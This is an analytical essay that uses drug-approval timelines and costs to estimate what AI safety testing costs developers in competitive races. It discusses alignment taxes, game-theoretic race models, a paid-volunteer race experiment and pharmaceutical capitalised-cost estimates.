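# What drug approval delays suggest about the cost of AI safety work under competition

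## Delay, overhead and drug approval

Safety work on a new product takes time, resources or both. Drugmakers have faced both demands for decades. In the United States, they may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, which requires years of testing. Economists and physicians therefore have a long record of the losses from delay and of what happens when a government shortens it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face related burdens when they test a model before release while their rivals prepare to release theirs. Their record is much shorter, so this section draws on the evidence from drugs.

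A company that could start selling a finished AI model on 1 March might decide to wait for the result of a three-month safety test, which would move the launch to 1 June. This is a *serial delay*, meaning calendar time added to a release because a safety step must finish before the next step can begin. The company might also pass every answer through a filter for dangerous instructions, which adds 10% to the cost of running the model. The filter is *overhead*, meaning money, staff or compute (processing power) used for safety, or performance lost to it, without moving the release date. The test delays the launch once, while the extra 10% continues for as long as the company sells the model.

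Suppose the company is also waiting for servers, which arrive on 1 May. The test still lasts three months, but even without it the company could not launch until 1 May, so the serial delay is one month. The delay depends on the *critical path*, the chain of dependent steps that sets the earliest possible release date. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, teaches the same idea to people who check government schedules. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* also defines "float" as the time by which a step can slip before the finish date moves. Here the servers have a month of float and the test has none. If the company could begin the test a month earlier, on a nearly finished version of the model, the test would delay nothing and would add only overhead.

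### Alignment taxes

AI researchers often discuss these costs as an "alignment tax": the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it do what people intend) compared with leaving it unaligned. The EA Forum's entry on the term credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses, which are to find ways of paying the tax and to find ways of lowering it. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote while working at OpenAI, divided the tax itself:

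- A *performance tax* is a loss of ability at some task, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment: researcher time, compute, pay for the people who give feedback.
- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model, which has learned from a mass of text but not yet how to behave, to a sufficiently aligned one.

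Performance and development taxes are overhead. The time-to-deployment tax is serial delay, but as in the server example, calendar time spent on alignment delays the release only if nothing else would have held it up. Researchers' salaries are overhead, but their work also adds serial delay if the release has to wait for them to finish.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra compute an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. A model that must attempt every task twice, with the better attempt kept, uses double the compute, a tax of 100%. In his next example, the model makes four attempts on 10% of tasks, and he multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%. The correct figure is 30%, because one of those four attempts would have happened anyway. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one attempt and 10 take four, which makes 130 attempts instead of 100. In general, making *k* attempts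 on a share *p* of tasks gives a tax of *p*(*k* − 1).

The tax can also be negative. OpenAI made InstructGPT by giving GPT-3 extra training in following instructions, and Leike reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. He guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3.

Leike's time figures are dated, but they show what makes up a serial delay. To align a model, OpenAI collected prompts and then demonstrations, did a first round of training, collected comparisons between answers, trained a model to score answers, trained the main model against those scores, and finally had people evaluate the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3. Later the team could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the saving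 to last, since more capable models would at some point need different techniques, and the infrastructure for those was still being built.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can keep up with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others or not much later. Kokotajlo imagined a contest in which the first AI system past some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain control of everything. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses that contest, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. In a second scenario, AI systems spread through the economy over decades, and the same 100 days hardly matter. He meant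 both as illustrations, not forecasts. A commenter on the post remarked that developers can usually trade performance against cost continuously, so the two can count as a single quantity. That is a fair reason to put lost performance under overhead, alongside money, though dates are harder to trade.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug approval follows a fixed order, and the FDA publishes typical lengths for its stages. The figures below come from the FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case about an invented company with a diabetes drug, and *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical trials.

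| Step | Typical length | Does the next step wait for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory and animal work | 3–6 years | Yes, except for some long animal studies |
| FDA check before the first human trial | 30 days | Yes |
| Phase 1: 20–100 people | Several months | Mostly |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Mostly |
| Phase 3: 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Yes |
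| FDA review of the application | 6–12 months | Yes |
| Monitoring after sale | As long as the drug is on the market | No |

Drug companies start with tens of thousands of candidate substances and discard nearly all of them. Before testing a remaining candidate in people, a company sends the FDA its plan for the first trial and its animal results, including short-term toxicity studies in two species. It then waits 30 days while the agency decides whether the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. This review has to come before the trial because it is meant to protect those volunteers. Other animal studies, which test whether the drug causes cancer or birth defects, can continue during the early trials because only the larger and longer trials depend on them.

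Phase 1 establishes how much of the drug people can tolerate and what happens to it in the body. Phase 2 tests it in patients with the disease for signs that it works and for common side effects, but includes too few patients to settle either question. Phase 3 must answer both well enough for a decision on approval. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, phase 1 should yield enough information to design scientifically valid phase 2 studies, and phase 3 begins after there is preliminary evidence of effectiveness. The rule also allows the phases to overlap.

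Running the phases in order also saves money and puts fewer patients through trials. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs in phase 1 move on, as do 33% of those in phase 2 and 25–30% of those in phase 3. So of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 23 reach phase 3 and six or seven get through it. A company that started all three phases at once would run 100 large trials instead of 23, and would have to guess the dose in each one.

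Some of the delay in drug approval is time needed to measure a drug's safety. For drugs that people will take for a long time against conditions that do not threaten their lives, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in the 1990s on how many patients should take the drug, and for how long, before approval. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) gives the numbers as 300 to 600 patients for six months, 100 for at least a year, and about 1,500 people in all. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the company can be reasonably sure that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no reactions would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. With 300 patients the upper limit would fall to about 1%, but they would still have to take the drug for a year.

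Even so, not all of that year has to delay approval. For an ordinary drug of this kind, the company can usually apply with six months of data and send the twelve-month results before the decision, so the last patients can finish their year during the review.

Some of the time between phases involves no testing. Companies usually run each phase as a separate study, and FDA's *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program* (2026) describes a general hiatus between the end of one and the start of the next. Axios, in *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026), reported commissioner Marty Makary's estimate that 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and the application is "dead time", spent on paperwork and other administration. If trials take six or seven years, that would be about three years. Makary gave the number while promoting real-time trials,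 so it is better read as a rough claim than as a measurement, but even a much smaller share would be long compared with the review.

After phase 3, the company submits its application, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete. If it is, physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or missing data, as FDA's *Step 4* explains. FDA inspectors also visit the factory. In return for user fees from drugmakers, the agency agreed to a target time for reviews, known as the review clock. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is 12 months from receipt, or eight for a priority drug. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) examined 637 applications from 2014 to 2018 and found that the FDA finished 97% of its first reviews on time. However, a first review can end in a refusal, and the company must then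 answer a list of deficiencies before a new round begins.

Safety work continues after approval. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,500 participants has about a 14% chance of including at least one case. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of harm after approval and can add warnings to a drug's label. Biotility's *Drug development overview* explains that the full picture of a drug's safety emerges over months and years on the market. The company can sell the drug during that time, so monitoring costs money but causes no delay. This makes it the closest thing in medicine to the 10% filter.

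### Gathering evidence and reading it

Most of the delay comes before the FDA begins its review. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) measured the time from first human trial to approval for 405 new drugs that the agency approved between 2010 and 2020. The median was 8.3 years, including review. A standard 12-month review is about an eighth of that, so a typical drug would still take more than seven years even if review were instant.

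Faster review helps at the margin. Brown and colleagues found that priority status was associated with a review 103 days shorter, other things equal. They found no significant link between priority status and total development time, but noted that their data may have been too limited to detect one. Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009) cites Tufts University figures showing that the average review had fallen to 1.1 years by 2005–07, but trials had lengthened, and the two together still took about eight years.

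So it matters which part of the time a reform shortens. A recent FDA voucher programme, the subject of RAPS's *DIA*, promises reviews of one to two months, but this shortens only the time the FDA spends reading applications. Operation Trialblazer, a federal plan from 2026, aims to shorten the earlier stages. One part of it, described in Wu (2026), *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, pairs drugmakers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner. Neither reform makes a badly designed trial informative. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of a company that sells AI for clinical trials, made that objection in Bilodeau (2026), *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, saying that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success".

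A regulator can also ask for less evidence. The FDA used to generally expect two large controlled trials. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) replaced that expectation with one trial plus supporting evidence of other kinds. The agency's draft guidance of June 2026, analysed in Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), puts the same standard at the centre of development planning. Practice had already changed by then. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on one study. A company that would have run its two trials side by side saves the cost of the second but perhaps no time. It saves years only if the second trial would have waited for the first.

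### When money buys time

A company can trade some delay for more overhead. GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists the usual methods. "Crashing" means adding people or equipment to a step to finish it sooner. A drugmaker can open more trial sites to enrol patients faster, or hire more statisticians to shorten the gap after a phase ends. "Fast tracking" means starting a step before the one it depends on has finished. Both methods help only on the critical path. Adding staff to a step with float costs money without changing the finish date.

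The failure rates give a rough estimate of what fast tracking costs. If a company prepares the phase 3 trial of every drug while phase 2 is still running, it pays for three preparations for each one it uses, since only a third of drugs go on to phase 3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the months saved, but a drugmaker with one promising product and little cash may have to wait even if it is.

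OpenAI's drop from nine months to three was a similar conversion, because the data and code it had paid for on one model saved time on the next. The three-month test from the start of this section might also get shorter. A second team could roughly halve the time if the test consists of thousands of separate trials of the model. But if the test consists of watching how the model behaves over three months of use, a second team would see more cases without finishing any sooner.

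GAO warns that crashing can lower quality when less experienced people do the work in a hurry, and that fast tracking adds risk when steps that belong in sequence run in parallel. When the work is a safety check, the loss of quality may not show until after release.

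## Theory and a laboratory test of races

A company that delays a launch by a month gets its sales a month late, and if it has a rival, it may also lose first place and most of the market. Economists have built several models of how much first place matters and what firms do to keep it, and one experiment had paid volunteers compete in a race.

### One month in a race between two firms

Firms A and B are equally far along with competing products. The first to launch will earn $10 billion and the other $4 billion. Neither can predict its finishing date exactly. The difference between the two dates follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of three months, so the firms launch within three months of each other about two times in three. Each has an even chance of being first and expects to earn $7 billion.

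Suppose A adds a one-month safety test to its critical path and B does not. A delay that only one competitor bears is a *unilateral delay*. After a delay of *d* months, A comes first with probability Φ(−*d*/3), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. For one month that is 37%, so A expects 4 + 6 × 0.37, or $6.2 billion. The delay costs it about $0.8 billion. For small delays near even odds, each month lowers A's probability of coming first by about 0.133 (the height of the standard curve at its centre, 0.399, divided by 3), so the monthly cost can be approximated as 6 × 0.133, or $0.8 billion.

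Later months cost less because A has less chance left to lose. The second month costs $0.7 billion and the third a little under $0.6 billion. After six months A has a 2% chance of being first and has lost nearly all of the $3 billion at stake.

B gains whatever A loses, so A's month of testing raises B's expected earnings to $7.8 billion. If A could instead run the same test without delaying its launch, by spending $0.8 billion on overhead such as extra staff and compute, it would also expect $6.2 billion. But the odds would stay even, and B would still expect $7 billion, which is $0.8 billion less than if A delayed.

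Suppose a rule makes both firms test for a month. This *common delay* leaves the odds even. Each firm receives its expected $7 billion a month later, which costs it about $0.06 billion at a discount rate of 10% a year. A loses about 14 times as much when it takes the month alone.

This changes which tests are worth running. Suppose the test would catch a defect that would otherwise cost the firm $5 billion in recalls and lawsuits. If A tests alone, it benefits only if the chance of such a defect is above 16% (0.8 divided by 5). Under the common rule, the threshold is about 1%. If the true chance is 5%, both firms would be better off with the rule, but neither would run the test without it.

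The cost of a lone month also depends on a firm's *lead*, the time by which it is ahead of the next competitor, and on how predictable the dates are. The table gives this cost in billions of dollars, without discounting.

| Position of the firm that delays | Standard deviation 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 2.05 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 3 months ahead | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
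| 6 months ahead | less than 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

When dates are predictable, a firm with a three-month lead loses almost nothing by delaying a month, but a firm that is level with its rival loses two-thirds of what it has at stake. When dates are very uncertain, a one-month delay by only one firm costs it little, whoever is ahead. The cost also scales with the gap between the prizes. If the first firm earned $7.5 billion and the second $6.5 billion, the same delay in an even race with the original three-month spread would cost only $0.13 billion.

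Safety overhead leaves the firms' order unchanged only when its cost is purely financial. Suppose customers treat a product that is 2% worse as if it had arrived a month later. A safety filter that makes A's product 2% worse then cuts A's chance of winning to 37%, even though its launch date is the same. If B adds the same filter, the odds are even again. Safety spending can also lower a firm's chance of winning when its budget is fixed, because compute used for safety is no longer available for development.

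### When the safe firm is both slower and poorer

Much of the formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two firms racing through *W* rounds of development. In each round the firms share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. A safe firm pays a cost *c* every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The safe firm's extra cost and slower speed correspond closely to overhead and serial delay.

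In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income from any round. Two safe firms split the prize after *W* rounds. Two unsafe firms split it after *W*/*s* rounds, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Mutual safety therefore pays better when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe firms are 50% faster, *p* must be above 33%.

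Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe firm gets half the prize against another safe firm and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one, and gets it sooner. When the payoffs from both kinds of match are added up, safety spreads only if the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in the same example. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, firms drift into being unsafe even though all of them would earn more if all were safe. With five firms in the race, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

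The cost *c* appears in neither formula, so in a short race speed alone sets the thresholds. If unsafe firms were only 1% faster, the troublesome range would run from 1% to 67%, because the model assumes that the faster firm always wins. That assumption is too strong for most real projects. On a two-year project, 1% is about a week, which would move the odds by about three percentage points in the invented race between A and B.

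In a long race the prize is so distant that the choice between safe and unsafe work depends on income per round, so the cost of safety matters again. If *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, and nobody detects unsafe work, two unsafe firms earn 2 each per round. A safe firm facing an unsafe one earns 0.6, which is 1.4 less. The cost of safety accounts for 1 of this difference, and the market share lost by being slower accounts for the other 0.4.

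The firms jointly now do better by being safe if *p* is above 2*c*/*b*, or 50%, and halving the cost halves the threshold. Speed doesn't affect this threshold, because two fast firms share the market just as two slow ones do. Speed does matter when a safe firm competes with an unsafe one. Firms that are always safe then hold their own if the risk exceeds 64%. Removing the speed difference lowers that figure to 50%, while removing the cost instead lowers it to 18%. In this example, then, the cost of safety handicaps safe firms more than their slower speed does in a long race.

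Firms that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do better, since they need a risk of only 25% to stay safe. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, they stay safe even though, in the model, every firm would earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage speed in such cases. But the model includes only the firms' own earnings, so the conclusion would not hold for a product whose failures hurt the public.

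*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) dropped the assumption that every firm competes with every other. When a few firms had many rivals and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much less common in both short and long races. Giving every firm the same small number of rivals made almost no difference.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, describes a different trade-off. In their model, developers have no deadlines to meet. Each divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps it compete. The cost of safety is all overhead, and it affects who wins because it reduces spending on performance.

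Jensen and his co-authors asked what happens when compute gets cheaper. If the competitors are alike, safety improves only if extra spending on both safety and performance raises safety more than performance. If more capable systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper compute makes things worse, and a higher price would help. They also found that a competitor with an overwhelming advantage has room to be careful, while a small advantage can be worse than none, because the firm behind gives up safety to catch up. A modest subsidy therefore usually does more good if it goes to the leader rather than a laggard. They thought subsidies with conditions were more promising, such as a discount on compute for developers who pass a safety audit.

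### The value of a month when everyone shares the risk

In the race between A and B, a defect hurts only the firm that sells it. Some people who study AI worry about a catastrophe that would ruin every developer and everyone else. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled that case in November 2026. In the model, three laboratories progress from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use to make models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

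A catastrophe can happen in any month. The danger rises with capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but is exposed to the danger for longer. Gan measures the net effect with the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period). If safety research produced no knowledge, this value would be negative, because delay would only prolong the exposure.

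If one rule slows all three laboratories together, the only loss is from discounting, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes a hazard of at least 0.25%. A laboratory choosing for itself bears the same loss but counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, since its rivals bear the rest. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if it removes a hazard of at least 0.75%.

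Gan also accounts for the contest to be first, assuming that a month's head start raises a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3% to 35.0%, which improves its prospects by 2.5%. With discounting, a month is worth 2.75% to the laboratory. Because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard, it would accept a month's delay only if that reduced the hazard by at least 8.3%.

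This is a gentler contest than the one between A and B, where a lone month costs 11% of expected earnings. It still has a large effect on the outcome:

| Who decides, and what they count | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
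| Each laboratory, racing, but counting all the hazard from its own work | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each laboratory, with no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from putting the 3.1% share into Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's. Cutting research to almost nothing does not stop progress, because the compute each laboratory owns doubles every six months. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months.

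Removing the reward for speed closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. The share attributed to the contest depends on the order of the changes, so this doesn't mean that the contest causes 91% of the danger. If each laboratory first starts to count all the hazard from its own work, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times the weight to every gain from speed.

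One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If it alone cuts research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. The rivals' projects still produce most of the hazard, and the rivals still compete with each other. Gan adds that a voluntary pledge would collapse, since every signatory would gain by speeding up again. Even with the delay capped at 12 months, the best common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%, compared with 57% when one laboratory acts alone.

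Gan also tested more safety research instead of more time. When all three laboratories put 25% of their compute into safety research, five times the original share, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. It would fall further if they kept their old pace, but they move compute from customers to capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. On these numbers, a rule that requires more safety research leaves the incentive to hurry intact. Gan makes the same point about the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed.

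All these figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% research share. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until the imaginary laboratories chose that share. The contest had to be strong, because little else in the model could make a laboratory race at such a risk. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks to 21 points, and the contest accounts for an average of 44% of it over the two orders, against 65% in the main case. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed behaviour. The comparison between one laboratory and a common rule is more useful than the 69 months, which are not a forecast.

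### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a pace once and keep it, but real companies can change speed as they learn what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability current safety methods can handle, rises at a steady rate between those two speeds. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once either exceeds it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

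Both firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or stop to wait for it. Once level, both advance at the speed of the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh asked which of these arrangements is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by being the only one to depart from it.

Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster than under pacing by (2 − 1) × 0.5, or 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, 2 × 0.5, or 1, because it loses its own growth and gets nothing in return from the rival. The outcome depends on where the hazard lies relative to these two numbers:

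- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. The danger is too small to be worth the lost growth, even if both firms slow down.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both arrangements are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

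"Hazard" here means the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold just as unattractive as the real, rising danger does. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs and makes pacing easier to sustain. Patience has the same effect when the danger grows with distance from the threshold, because most of the risk from a race then comes late.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's cases has a hazard of 0.9, inside the middle range. A firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up, then starts racing again, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed, because it gave up its lead for only a short period without risk. If the rival had stopped racing once it caught up, the same slowdown would have left the leader better off.

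Restraint is harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's unreleased models. Suppose each firm learns of the other's progress six months late, and safety work halves a firm's speed. A firm that dropped safety work could then build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. If the hazard is very low, restraint fails regardless of the lag, and if it is very high, restraint holds regardless. Between these extremes, restraint holds only if the lag is short enough.

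Fudenberg and Koh's formula shows why. With their growth rates and discount rate, and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, a firm that keeps pacing earns 0.40 on the model's scale. A firm that breaks away earns 0.34 if it is caught at once and 0.42 if it is never caught. Breaking away earns more than pacing once detection takes longer than about 0.6 of the model's unit of time. Outside evaluators working inside both companies, one of Fudenberg and Koh's suggestions, could shorten this lag.

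Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge of restraint will not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can hold without any government if the danger is large and visible enough. Much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the problem. A firm in Gan's model cannot punish a rival that speeds up, because everyone has already chosen a pace, and he lists this among the model's limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of a race deters both firms from abandoning restraint.

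Gan assumes that laboratories race at a 75% chance of catastrophe and works out how strong the contest must be to explain it. Fudenberg and Koh instead fix the rewards of the contest and work out whether firms would race at all. In their model, firms don't race if the hazard is high enough. So if real companies did race despite such odds, it would suggest either that they value first place very highly or that they don't believe the odds.

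A third model shows how much depends on whether slowing down makes a firm safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it. A competitor that waits is exposed to its rival's catastrophe instead of its own. The harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether it races or waits, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to discourage racing. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because, in their model, a leader that pauses can keep the whole industry out of danger, at least until its rival catches up. Their assumption is more plausible for a developer with a clear lead, and Tan's is more plausible when several developers are about level.

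Tan argues for several remedies, including making the winner share its prize. In the example of A and B, if the winner had to give the other firm $1.5 billion, the gap between them would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion, and the cost of a month's delay by only one firm would fall from $0.8 billion to $0.4 billion.

### Paid volunteers in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. The study enrolled 471 volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and analysed the choices of 338, mostly in pairs.

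Each participant played a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. The income per round was the same as in the long-race example from Han's earlier model: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if they differed, 0.6 for the Safe player and 2.4 for the Unsafe player. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

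Choosing Unsafe put only the winner at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the treatment, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. In the 10% treatment, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. Always choosing Unsafe would give them an expected 27 points each in the 60% treatment and 7 in the 90% treatment.

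Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe often. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small). They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often participants chose Unsafe, but found no significant link.

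The 10% treatment differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added this treatment after seeing the first results and ran it months later with a different mix of people, which weakens the evidence. In the 10% treatment, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. After the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments were no longer statistically significant.

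The clearest pattern was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the copying strategy in Han's model and the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's, where a firm races if it expects its rival to. The researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, but it held in every version of their main analysis. They caution that it is an association. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the rival's last move.

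There is much less evidence that falling behind, which gave the paper its title, makes players choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). In the simpler analyses, which estimated one effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly so. Jensen and his co-authors may still be right that laggards give up safety to catch up, but this experiment does little to confirm it.

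Frequent unsafe play doesn't have to mean recklessness, either. A player who chose Unsafe once and Safe in every other round would beat an opponent who always chose Safe by half a step. Over nine rounds in the 60% treatment, that player's risk of a setback would be less than 7%. Some participants may have worked out that the game rewarded choosing Unsafe once.

The experiment shows that a rival's conduct can matter more than the size of one's own risk, even among people with no history of rivalry and little to gain. Evidence from companies is needed to tell how often their managers react the same way. The bonus in the experiment was at most £5, and the whole session took about 20 minutes. Participants had no employees, regulators or reputation to think about, and their failures hurt nobody else. Every race also had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without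 competition.

Safe play brought in less money each round and moved the player forward more slowly, so the design also does not show whether participants who chose Unsafe were avoiding the lower earnings, the slower progress or both. A version in which safety only reduced earnings for some players and only slowed progress for others would separate the two effects.

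## What a month is worth to a drugmaker

Economists can partly separate what drugmakers lose to delay from what they spend on testing. Companies record their testing costs, and economists can estimate from sales records what companies lose while a drug is late.

### How waiting adds to the cost of a drug

In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen surveyed ten companies about 106 randomly selected drugs that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. They estimated that a company spends $1,395 million in cash for each new drug it gets approved, in 2013 dollars. Most of that goes on drugs that fail. A company spends an average of $114 million on trials for each drug it starts testing in people, but only 11.8% of those drugs reach the market, so trials cost $965 million for each one that does. Laboratory and animal work adds $430 million.

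Investors could have earned a return on this money elsewhere while they waited. DiMasi and colleagues therefore added interest from the time of spending until approval, at 10.5% a year above inflation, their estimate of the return investors expect from drug companies. This brings the total, known as the capitalised cost, to $2,558 million. The interest is the cost of time, and it accounts for $1,163 million, or 45% of the total.

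Phase 3 trials show how the calculation works. A drug that reaches phase 3 costs $255.4 million in that phase. The phase begins 46.7 months before approval on average and lasts 45.1 months, so the midpoint of the spending is about two years before approval. Two years of interest at 10.5% a year turns $255.4 million into $312 million (255.4 × 1.105²). Charging interest on each month's spending separately gives the published figure of $314 million.

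If approval then slipped by a month, all earlier spending would carry another month of interest, or about 0.84%. This would raise the cost of phase 3 by $2.6 million and the full capitalised cost by $21 million, although the company would have no new bills to pay. The $21 million is how much more the drug must earn to have been worth starting. It shouldn't be added to the loss from late sales, because once the company has spent its money, a delay hurts it by postponing or destroying income.

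Capitalised cost was 2.45 times as high as in the team's previous study, whose drugs won approval about 11 years earlier on average. Higher cash spending on its own would have raised the cost by 85.5%, and more frequent failure on its own would have raised it by 47.3%. The changes in development and review times would have lowered it by 5.6%, so delay did not cause the increase.

### Disputes over the estimate

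Nobody outside the project can check the survey, because the companies supplied their figures in confidence. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, asked for the number of patients in the trials and the cost per patient, so that others could compare the figures with public data. He also objected that DiMasi and colleagues had inferred the cost of early research from the companies' total annual spending instead of using records of individual projects. They assigned 30.8% of that spending to work before human trials. The estimate of early costs matters for the cost of time because early spending carries the most interest. With interest, the cost of laboratory and animal work grows from $430 million to $1,098 million, while the cost of trials grows from $965 million to $1,460 million.

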